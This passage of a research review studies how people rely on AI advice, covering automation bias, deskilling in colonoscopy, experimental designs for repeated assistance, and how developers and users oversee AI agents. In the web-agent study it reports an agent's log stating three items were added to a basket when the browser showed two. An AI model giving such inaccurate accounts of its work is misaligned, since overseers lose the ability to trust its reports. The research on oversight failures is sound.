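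In this model, an experimenter can therefore separate the two. Subtracting the score on wrong advice from the score on correct advice gives f, here 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20. Dividing the score on wrong advice by 1 − f gives people's accuracy on the cases they judged themselves, here 0.52/0.80 = 0.65.

The method is somewhat less reliable on real data because an AI's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. Suppose people working alone average 75% accuracy, with 78% on the cases the AI gets right and 48% on the cases it gets wrong. The gap is then 30 points even though nobody has seen the AI's advice. The remedy is to have other people judge the same cases without advice, as Manzey and colleagues did with their manual group and Sarter and Schroeder did with their baseline pilots.

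People also choose when to rely on advice. In face matching, they moved much more towards the nearly-always-wrong machine's answers on hard pairs than on normal ones. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and unaided people get 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. If they follow the AI on 40% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, they score 84% when its advice is right and 64% when it is wrong. The gap correctly gives f = 0.2, but the second step puts unaided accuracy at 80% instead of the true 75%. Selective reliance could therefore hide a small loss of ability.

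The life-support experiment shows another limit. On the fault with the wrong diagnosis, 57% of students with an aid answered correctly, compared with 93% of those without one. If every error beyond the rate without an aid came from unthinking reliance, f would be about 0.38. Students without an aid identified 91% of the ordinary faults, so the model predicts that students with one would identify about 94%. They actually identified close to 100%. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single fault and 14 students without an aid, but a result above the prediction makes sense. Students could confirm a correct diagnosis more easily than they could have worked it out themselves, so the aid helped even those who checked it.

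Reliance alone does not fully describe what those students did, although it reproduces the main pattern in the results. An experiment that compares only right and wrong suggestions cannot rule out either explanation. Including cases with no suggestion would help distinguish them, because reliance alone would not lower accuracy on those cases.

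## Whether separate judgments are really separate

Cases without an AI suggestion can reveal a loss of ability only if the experimenter accounts for what people did beforehand. Even if the pairs of faces in a study are unrelated, someone who judges the thirtieth pair alone, after judging 29 with an AI's help, may not judge it as they would have judged the first.

Even if the photographs are unrelated, the person looking at them may become more trusting, less careful, more tired or less practised over time. A long series of separate judgments could then produce some of the same results as supervisory control. The view that out-of-the-loop effects need a changing situation depends on each case being a fresh start for the person too.

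### What can build up over a series

Trust in an AI carries over even between unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten trials each of checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The same simulated AI assistant was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. On each trial, people either gave their own answer or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

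People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left the earlier estimate out of the analysis. A habit of giving high ratings might explain the first finding, but it can't easily explain the second, because the researchers assigned the order of tasks at random. People who thought the AI more accurate also let it answer more often.

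Learning about the AI's errors is different from simply trusting it more or less. Someone who notices that a face-matching system fails on blurred photographs can check those and accept its other suggestions. Biswas and colleagues measured a simpler kind of learning, about the AI's overall accuracy, and compared it with an ideal rule:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t).

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of outcomes seen so far, and n₀ is the number of earlier outcomes that the starting belief counts as. If someone starts at 70% and that belief counts as nine outcomes, an AI mistake on the first trial should lower the belief by 0.7/10, or 7 percentage points. On average, people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the rule requires. They learned slowly even though they saw the correct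 answer every time, which people at work often don't.

People can check less without any change in how much they trust the AI. A person may believe throughout that the AI is right 90% of the time, but stop comparing the photographs because it takes effort and rarely changes the answer. Fatigue can also reduce checking, but it affects people who work without an AI too, so an experiment needs an unassisted group that judges the same number of cases. Loss of practice is harder to detect because it may not affect the results until the AI is removed.

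Fatigue, lack of practice and excessive trust all differ from losing track of a changing situation. A plant operator who has lost track lacks information about the plant's current state, which a full record of the last ten minutes would supply. Someone with one of the other problems already has the whole case on the screen, and a record of the previous 29 pairs of photographs would not help them judge the next one.

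The exception is a change in the AI itself. Its accuracy carries over from case to case, so people can lose track of it. In the face-matching study, people who started with an accurate machine kept relying on it after it became less accurate. Like the operator who doesn't know about the leak, they had outdated beliefs, but about the machine rather than the photographs.

### Four effects of getting help

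Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, provide a way to measure these changes. They compare how people would do on the same case, number t in a series, after different histories of assistance. Let Y be the average result on that case. They define four effects:

- The global effect is the difference between always and never having help: τ = Y(assisted on every case up to and including t) − Y(never assisted).
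- The immediate effect is the difference that help makes the first time: δ = Y(first assisted on case t) − Y(never assisted).
- The habituation effect is the difference between having help after long exposure and having it for the first time: Δ = Y(assisted on every case up to and including t) − Y(first assisted on case t).
- The skilling effect is the difference in unassisted performance between people who have just lost their help and people who never had any: λ = Y(assisted on every case before t, but not on t) − Y(never assisted).

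The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, τ = δ + Δ, because the result for people assisted for the first time cancels out. The skilling effect is separate, and its sign suggests whether using the AI has made people worse at the task (negative) or taught them something (positive).

Suppose four groups reach case 51 with different histories. The percentages are invented.

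| First 50 cases | Case 51 | Correct on case 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | Unassisted | 70% |
| Unassisted | Assisted | 78% |
| Assisted | Assisted | 75% |
| Assisted | Unassisted | 66% |

The global effect is 75 − 70 = +5 percentage points, and the immediate effect is 78 − 70 = +8. The habituation effect is 75 − 78 = −3, and the skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4. The AI still helps after fifty cases, but less than at first. Taking it away at that point lowers accuracy by 9 points, from 75% to 66%. Five of those points are the lost benefit of the AI, and only the other four are a loss of ability.

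A negative habituation effect does not show what has changed. In the earlier model of reliance, suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases, people are right on 70% by themselves, and they follow the AI unthinkingly on 40%. When they first get help, they score 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 78%. If fifty assisted cases lower their own accuracy to 66% and they rely on the AI as much as before, they score 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.6 = 75.6%. Loss of ability alone would account for 2.4 of the 3 points.

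People can also become much worse at catching errors even when the habituation effect is positive. In the earlier example, heavier reliance raised overall accuracy by 6 points but halved accuracy when the advice was wrong. If reliance grew like that over a series, the habituation effect would be +6 points. Researchers interested in the lumberjack effect therefore need to calculate habituation separately for right and wrong advice.

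### Why randomising each case can mislead

Most trials don't examine whether the effect of assistance changes with exposure or lingers after it ends. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least one person got help more than once, and half of the trials asked each person for 28 decisions or fewer. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined either question. This count is approximate, because an AI tool did the screening and a single person checked the data it extracted, changing the entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials. The 274 trials also include 21 before-and-after comparisons that did not randomise assistance.

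In 52 of the trials, the researchers randomised assistance case by case, so each person worked with the AI on some cases and without it on others. The purpose is usually to estimate the global effect, but someone who gets help on half the cases gets only about half the exposure of someone who always has it. The design still seems efficient, because each person serves as their own comparison.

Wang and Baiocchi calculated the resulting error for three simple ways people might change. With growing automation bias, people agree with the AI more often the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. With growing alert fatigue, they agree less often after seeing it make mistakes. With gradual calibration, they learn to agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

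The table gives the error in the estimated global effect for a long experiment. p is the share of cases with assistance, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how strongly behaviour changes. The example uses p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2.

| Change in behaviour | Error in the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −8 points |
| Growing alert fatigue | +(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +0.8 points |
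| Gradual calibration | −(1 − p)β | −10 points |

In the first row, constant help would raise agreement with the AI by 20 percentage points, but help on half the cases raises it by only 10. On average, each extra point of agreement adds 0.9 points of accuracy from cases where the AI is right and subtracts 0.1 from cases where it is wrong, a net gain of 0.8. The experiment therefore understates the benefit of constant help by 10 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points.

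The experiment would also understate the harm by half, showing a 10-point fall in accuracy on wrong suggestions when constant help would cause a 20-point fall. If people come to rely more on the help as they go along, randomising it case by case makes the lumberjack pattern look weaker than it would be in constant use.

Alert fatigue instead makes the experiment overestimate the benefit of help, because people who always have help see more mistakes and so ignore more good advice than the experiment suggests. This error is small when the AI is right 90% of the time, since people see few mistakes, and largest when it is right 75% of the time. Under gradual calibration, people who get help on only half the cases have less chance to learn when to accept it, so the experiment again underestimates the benefit.

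All three models assume that the skilling effect is zero. If it isn't, the unassisted cases are also a poor comparison. In the example with case 51, if half the exposure produces half of each change, people would score 76.5% with help and 68% without it. The experiment would estimate a global effect of 8.5 points when the true one is 5, because the unaided accuracy used as the baseline would already have fallen.

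It is less clear how much carry-over occurs in practice. Wang and Baiocchi mention a field experiment that randomised an algorithm's recommendations across a judge's pretrial release decisions. The experimenters found no sign that help on one decision affected later ones, though they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose an alternative, the "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomises people to different schedules of help. Some people always have help, some never do, some start without it and get it at different points in the series, and the rest start with it and lose it at different points. On case 20, for example, researchers can estimate the immediate effect of help by comparing people who have just got it with people who have not yet had any. They can estimate the skilling effect from people who have just lost help.

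The staggered design needs many people because a series of T cases has 2T possible schedules, so five cases need at least ten people and fifty need at least 100. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 people when β was 0.2, and more than about 833 when β was 0.1. The median trial in the review had 89 people. The design's main advantage is that it can also estimate the other three effects, which case-by-case randomisation can't do without further assumptions. An experimenter who cares about only one point in the series would need only the four groups in the example.

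### Does reliance grow during an experiment?

In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Tong and colleagues examined whether long series of cases make people rely more on AI (*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*). Forty-seven people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a statistical model's prediction shown above the text. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, and randomised the order. Some people did all 50 in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In both groups, some people also saw highlighted words that explained the predictions.

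In the single session, the fitted share of people who followed the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the tenth. Among people given no explanations, the time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. These changes suggest that people were checking less, although practice may account for some of the extra speed.

Short sessions did not clearly help. Over the series, reliance on wrong predictions fell slightly among people who had short sessions and no explanations, but it rose among those who had explanations. Each condition had only about a dozen people, so this difference may be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so breaking up the work may not have made it less tiresome.

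Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether people had tired over the series or had come to trust the AI, and trust might grow however the cases were spaced. The experiment also had no group that worked without predictions and no group that first saw predictions late in the series. It therefore shows a trend among assisted people but does not establish that they habituated to the AI, since people may become careless over fifty biographies with or without one.

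### Experiments and trials that take the AI away

An earlier experiment by Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), reported in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, comes closest to measuring a skilling effect. They recruited 291 people in Britain to make five investment decisions in each of 12 simulated markets. Before each decision, four "experts" indicated whether the market was high or low. A hidden economic situation, fixed for all five decisions, determined which experts were reliable. People saw the result after every decision and could learn the pattern.

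For the first six markets, 149 of the participants also saw a prediction from a model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions then stopped without warning. The other 142 participants never saw any predictions. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the most money.

| Group | Markets 1–6 | Markets 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never had predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Had predictions in markets 1–6 | 71.7% | 61.9% |

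The predictions raised performance by 11.5 percentage points while people had them. Once they lost the predictions, the same people did 3.2 points worse than those who had never had them. The gap was nearly 5 points in the first market after the withdrawal and about 1 point in the last. The skilling effect concerns the first case after help ends, because people can start to learn again after that, so the early figure is closer to it. But neither group's performance changed significantly over the last six markets, so it's not certain that the gap closed. The published test also seems to treat all the decisions as independent, although each person made 30 of them in that stage, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it is.

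These people had learned less than they would have alone, but they had not lost a skill. Without predictions, they still scored higher than the other group had in its first market (55.6%), so they would seem to have improved if compared with beginners. While they had predictions, they overruled them less and less often, including the wrong ones, so they did not get better at detecting errors.

Reliance seems to explain part of the missed learning. The first prediction was wrong for 12% of the assisted group, or about 18 people. They then overruled 26% of predictions, compared with 20% for the rest of the group, and later scored 65.4% without help, compared with 61.4%. This difference is only suggestive (p < 0.08), but chance determined who saw an early mistake, so it isn't just that better learners were more sceptical.

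Professionals who already have the skill have more of it to lose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI's help in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

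*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no group of doctors who never used the AI, so changes in the patients or the season could account for some or all of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

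A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
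|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own earlier performance, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI, compared with before, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss of about five percentage points, not much smaller than the one in Poland.

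It also lacks a group that never had the AI, so it can't measure the skilling effect directly. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, who might have improved over the same period without the AI, just by doing more examinations. If so, finding them no better than before could hide the kind of missed learning that Bauer and colleagues observed. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

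Other work suggests that doctors can learn from AI. In a retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI later did better-quality work than those who had trained without it. The study has a comparison group, which the Polish and Norwegian studies lack, but with six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily produce the result. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, also calls the evidence "a reassuring signal".

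It is therefore unclear whether using AI in colonoscopy improves or erodes doctors' skills. Colonoscopy is also an imperfect example of one-shot classification. Each patient is a separate case, but the doctor moves the camera, and a growth can pass out of view before anyone notices it.

### A fresh case or a process already under way

Both the skilling effect and return-to-manual performance concern what people do after they lose an aid. In the market experiment, the predictions stopped between markets, so everyone began the next market from the start. In the Norwegian trial, the doctors likewise began each unaided examination with a new patient. By contrast, a plant operator whose automation fails during a fault takes over a process that is already off target.

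The skilling effect therefore corresponds to only one of Endsley and Kiris's two explanations for the out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of manual skill. It does not involve rebuilding situation awareness, because a new case has no earlier events for people to catch up on.

Suppose an operator who has always worked by hand corrects a fault in 60 seconds. A colleague who has supervised automation for months takes 70 seconds when working by hand from the start of the fault, and 100 seconds from the handover when the automation hands over halfway through. The first 10 extra seconds correspond to a skilling effect. The other 30 come from taking over a situation already under way, and experiments with separate cases can't measure them.

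The two measures also use different comparison groups. The skilling effect compares people who have lost an aid with people who never had one. The 2014 meta-analysis compared return-to-manual performance among people who had used different degrees of automation. Comparing a skilling effect of −3 percentage points with a correlation from the meta-analysis therefore can't show which setting does more harm.

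Some of the older return-to-manual experiments are nevertheless closer to the skilling effect than their name suggests. The life-support students did not take over a developing fault, so their loss probably came mostly from a lack of practice. People making separate judgments could plausibly lose practice in the same way, but their task has no plausible equivalent of a takeover in the middle of a fault.

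## Evidence from tasks that lie between the two settings

Running a plant and matching faces differ on nearly all six features, but some newer experiments use tasks that share some features with each, such as playing a turn-based game or supervising an AI agent. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It keeps working while its supervisor is away, but the supervisor can usually pause it and read what it did.

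If people show the out-of-the-loop problem in a task that lies between the two settings, the features that the task lacks can't be necessary for the problem. Few studies of these tasks can support that conclusion, because most lack either a machine failure or a comparison group with less automation.

### A fire that waits for the player

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a forest-fire game. The forest is a grid of 100 squares. On each turn, the player puts out one burning square, and the fire then spreads at random to some of the healthy squares next to those still burning. A square left burning burns out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy squares left when the fire is over.

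The player's actions on each turn determine what is burning on the next, so the state persists. But the map shows the whole forest, including how long each fire has left, so a player who wasn't concentrating five turns ago can still see everything they need to know now.

An AI trained on the game gives every burning square a value, scaled so that the best square gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player may choose only among squares whose value lies within a distance ε of the best. Suppose four squares are burning, with values 1, 0.95, 0.70 and 0. With ε = 0.1 the player can choose between the first two, and with ε = 1 among all four. With ε = 0 the player almost always has to take the AI's favourite. (A small random term sometimes lets in a square just below the cut-off.)

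So ε sets how much authority the machine has over the decision. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of values between 0 and 1, whereas the older experiments usually compared two or three levels of automation.

Players did best with ε at about 0.1, when the AI had removed most of the poor choices. They then lost 29.65% fewer squares to fire than people with a free choice, and 2.31% fewer than the AI playing alone. If people with a free choice lost 40 squares, players with the best restriction would lose about 28.1 and the AI alone about 28.8. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the AI's ranking of the squares, and the players' own choices added a little.

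These figures describe routine performance. The study did not test a return to manual work or wrong advice, and it did not measure awareness. The closest case to wrong advice would be a turn on which the AI had ruled out the best square. Players could not have overruled the AI on such a turn, and the published averages don't separate these turns from the rest.

Further analysis of the data could show more about the return to manual work. Each person played at several values of ε, in games assigned at random, and most of the values were 0.3 or lower, so many free-choice games must have come straight after a restricted one. Comparing those games with free-choice games that came first would give a rough estimate of the skilling effect, though only after a few minutes of help.

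### Vehicles that don't wait

In the vehicle-monitoring experiment, events moved fast whatever the participant did. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. The vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds, then a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, which takes a little over three seconds. When ready, the participant pressed a key and reported how many vehicles had approached, where they had come from and in what order.

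In some trials, participants watched camera views on three monitors. In others, the screens were off and a vest vibrated at a point that indicated the direction of each danger. In the rest, they had both.

After every trial, participants filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire about how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to give it, and how well they understood it. The overall score is

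awareness = understanding + supply of attention − demand for attention.

For the drone, the average score was 15.98 with the cameras alone and 21.52 with the vest alone. Based on their own questionnaire ratings, people who saw nothing scored as more aware of their situation than people who were watching it. That may be partly right, because the vest indicated each danger directly, while people using the cameras had to find it themselves. But more than half of the 5.54-point difference, 3.27 points, came from lower average ratings of demand, which means only that the task felt less demanding. Better understanding contributed 1.95 points and greater supply 0.32.

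The participants' spoken reports would have been a better measure, because the researchers knew what had happened and could have checked the reports against it. The published analysis covers only the ratings. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this questionnaire reflected people's confidence more than their knowledge.

The vehicles' automation never failed or handed over control, and every participant had the same level of automation. The experiment therefore tested neither kind of failure. The tone also announced each danger, so participants did not have to stay alert through long quiet periods.

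With the cameras alone, the average awareness score was 21.28 for the car and 15.98 for the drone, and workload was higher for the drone. The participants' role was the same in both, but dangers to the drone could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions around the car. The complexity of the scene was therefore enough to change the score. If plant operators score lower on awareness than people comparing photographs, the reason may be a more complex scene rather than automation.

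### Tracking vessels from a submarine

Monica Tatasciore and her colleagues come closer to the question in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), because they varied the degree of automation and then made it fail. Students tracked the position and behaviour of moving vessels around a simulated submarine, and automation helped with only part of the work. The lower degree of automation helped them gather and analyse information, and the higher degree recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either stopped unexpectedly, which returned the students to manual work, or gave incorrect advice. The researchers measured the students' awareness by asking them questions during the task.

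The higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload compared with both the lower degree and no automation. The lower degree helped less and reduced situation awareness. Students in both groups coped when they had to work manually again, and the higher degree did not reduce situation awareness or return-to-manual performance more than the lower degree did.

This task has most of the features of the plant, yet moving from analysing information to recommending a decision did no extra harm. This adds to the doubts about the sharp loss that the 2014 meta-analysis reported at that step.

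A second experiment from the group, *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2021), compared automation that recommended an action with automation that carried it out. Students whose automation carried out the action had no loss of awareness or return-to-manual performance compared with students who had no automation. But when the automation started to misclassify vessels, the students whose automation acted for them were less likely to notice than those who only received recommendations. This fits the life-support experiment, in which manual control suffered only with the aid that carried out the actions.

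The group later studied a task much closer to AI-advised decisions. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (2023), people chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, with a recommendation that was sometimes wrong. Doing a second task at the same time made them worse at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. During the second task, they were also more inclined to agree with the system when it showed more of its reasoning. So competing tasks can make people worse at using advice even when each decision is separate.

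### How people supervise AI agents

Supervising an AI agent resembles supervisory control in that the agent's changes persist from one step to the next, and the agent keeps acting while the person does something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies findings from automation research directly to agents, but it is an argument and reports no new experiment.

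Supervising an agent also differs from operating a plant in two important ways: the person can often pause the agent, and the agent leaves a log. Suppose an agent has taken 120 steps and each takes ten seconds to check. If the person pauses the agent, catching up takes 20 minutes, and the work is no worse afterward. A plant operator who spent 20 minutes reading about what had already happened would probably have lost control of the plant. A person who loses track of an agent therefore loses time more than control, unless the agent has already done something irreversible.

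*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result, though they rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

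Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers had divided the work into small pieces, so each run was short and they could judge it by its result. When an agent went wrong mid-run, correcting it often failed. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, which a plant operator cannot do.

These developers therefore turned supervision into a series of reviews, which is closer to one-shot judgment than the agent's long run of actions would suggest. Their approach may not be unusual. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

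Each review of a coding agent's work is related to the others, because each adds to the same body of code. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the code was organised, because the agent had written it. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey in which 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their own understanding of their code. Everything they needed was on file, and it did not change while they read it. If these accounts are typical, people can lose track of a situation that persists from one review to the next, even when it is not changing in real time.

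The interviews and the survey collected reports of experience and did not measure performance. They did not test either kind of failure, ask participants about the state of a running agent, or record how long participants took to step in.

### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure performance, in an experiment where 36 people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions stated that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

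In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, 28 ended with the defect corrected. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts |
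|---|---|
| Silent-defect tasks | 71 |
| Person checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Person examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Person produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 |
| Person corrected it by this route | 26 |

Two more people corrected the defect by other means. Most people checked, but many of the checks could not have found the problem. In five cases, people had the decisive evidence on screen but did not understand it, much like the life-support students who opened the right readings and misremembered them. The code was not changing, so an outdated understanding of it can't explain these cases.

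Participants also rated their confidence after each task. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated tasks in which they missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the longer time includes making the correction. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%). Somebody who looks passive may be reading the code carefully, so outward activity is a poor measure of the active processing that Endsley and Kiris had in mind.

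A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. In the life-support experiment, one early mistake by the aid protected most students for the rest of the session, so the effect of seeing a failure may depend on the task.

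This study tested wrong output, which is equivalent to wrong advice. Participants could edit the code themselves, but the agent never stopped working, so the study did not test a return to manual work. The researchers collected ratings after each task but did not ask participants what the code did. A more serious limitation for this report is that no one wrote the code without the agent. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, with rates for individual tasks ranging from 8% to 75%. Some participants may have found the defects too hard to correct, regardless of who had written the code.

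### Agents that work while the person is busy

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that people supervised while it was running, whereas the coding agent finished its work before the person reviewed it. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent for three jobs at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, collecting recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could watch the agent's browser, take control of it, or read a log with screenshots.

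Of the 31 attempts that did not hit a time limit or a technical fault, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of 12 for the aquarium. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, though the browser showed only two. So a log can mislead someone who relies on it to catch up. Participants also found the log long and repetitive when they came back to a run, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

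In the second study, another 12 people judged whether the agent's answer to a finished task was right, using three different summaries of what it had done. They caught the fewest of the agent's errors when the summary was a flowchart of the process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with the display, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display (0.85). All three estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small.

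All three studies concern wrong output. In the first, people could take over the browser, but the researchers did not make the agent fail and then measure how well people did its job by hand. They measured how long people took to find errors, not how long they took to step in while the agent was going wrong. Neither they nor Dissanayake and colleagues stopped the agent and asked people what state it was in, so neither set of experiments shows directly whether people had lost track of it.

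### What the six features explain

The table places each task on the six features. "Optional" means that people could take over but never had to.

| Task | State persists | Time runs on | All evidence visible | Takeover | Other tasks | Failures rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | None planned |
| Vehicle monitoring | For seconds | For seconds | No | No | No | None |
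| Submarine tracking | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing vehicles for missions | No | No | Yes | No | Varied | No |
| Coding agent, experiment | Within a task | No | After the right test | Optional | No | No |
| Web agent, first study | Yes | Unless paused | In a long log | Optional | Yes | No |
| Developers' own agents | Yes | Unless paused | In code and logs | Optional | Often | Varies |

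People can miss a machine's errors even when most features of the plant setting are absent. The coding agent's work didn't change while participants examined it, they had nothing else to do, and four of the six tasks contained a defect, yet they failed to correct most of the silent ones. Face matching gave a similar result on hard pairs. This kind of failure doesn't seem to require a changing situation or a long run of correct operation. However, the coding experiment had no group working by hand, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to automation.

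Of the experiments in this section, only the submarine ones test a return to manual work. As in a plant, vessels kept moving, other tasks competed for attention, and the automation failed late, but students recovered about equally well after using either degree of automation. This suggests that these features are not sufficient to produce a large out-of-the-loop effect. The students had used the automation only briefly, so the result is weak evidence about people who have supervised it for months.

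Only the effect of competing tasks has direct experimental support, from the study of vehicles and missions. The evidence on the effect of a persistent state is weaker. The forest-fire game isolates that feature well but has no measure of failure, and the evidence that developers had difficulty with code they hadn't written comes from interviews.

No published experiment seems to vary both the task setting and the degree of automation. The submarine studies varied the degree of automation in a task that kept changing while participants worked, and the forest-fire study varied it in a task that stayed the same until they responded. Comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the task setting, because the studies also differ in their participants, machine and measure of success. The same problem arises in comparing the plant with the photographs.

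## Conclusions that have been carried from one setting to the other

Without experiments that compare the two settings directly, researchers and lawmakers often apply evidence from one to the other. Whether this is reasonable depends on what they need the evidence to show. A study of how people respond to wrong advice may help predict how they respond to it elsewhere, but it may be a poor guide to how well they take over a running system.

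### Whether recommendations leave people unaware

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) write in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* that people who get an AI's recommendation often have "little to no situation awareness". They cite no study for this, but reason from a common model that divides a decision into observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. They argue that the AI does the observing and orienting, so the person who approves the result doesn't know the situation.

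In many systems the AI analyses the evidence, but that doesn't necessarily make people unaware of it. A face-matching system analyses both photographs, for example, and the person can still look at them. People are bound to be unaware of the evidence only if the designers leave it off the screen.

Srivastava and colleagues ran an experiment in two phases. In each phase, 90 people recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars in ten separate cases, with no time limit. Only some participants first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle. Everyone then judged six charts of the planned trajectory, saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision.

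In the second phase, the AI was right in 60% of cases and failed in particular weather conditions. People who had seen the conditions were less likely to end up agreeing with it when it was wrong, F(2, 82) = 8.1, p < 0.001, but the others could not see the weather in which the AI made its mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that people catch more errors when they have the relevant information, although even then they agreed with roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. It can't show that recommendations reduce awareness, because everyone received them.

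The experiment is more informative about passive processing. Half the groups had to mark each trajectory chart as good, bad or uncertain, while the other half only looked at the charts. If working through the evidence protects people from wrong recommendations, the groups that marked the charts should have resisted them better. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), though a sample of this size could miss a moderate benefit.

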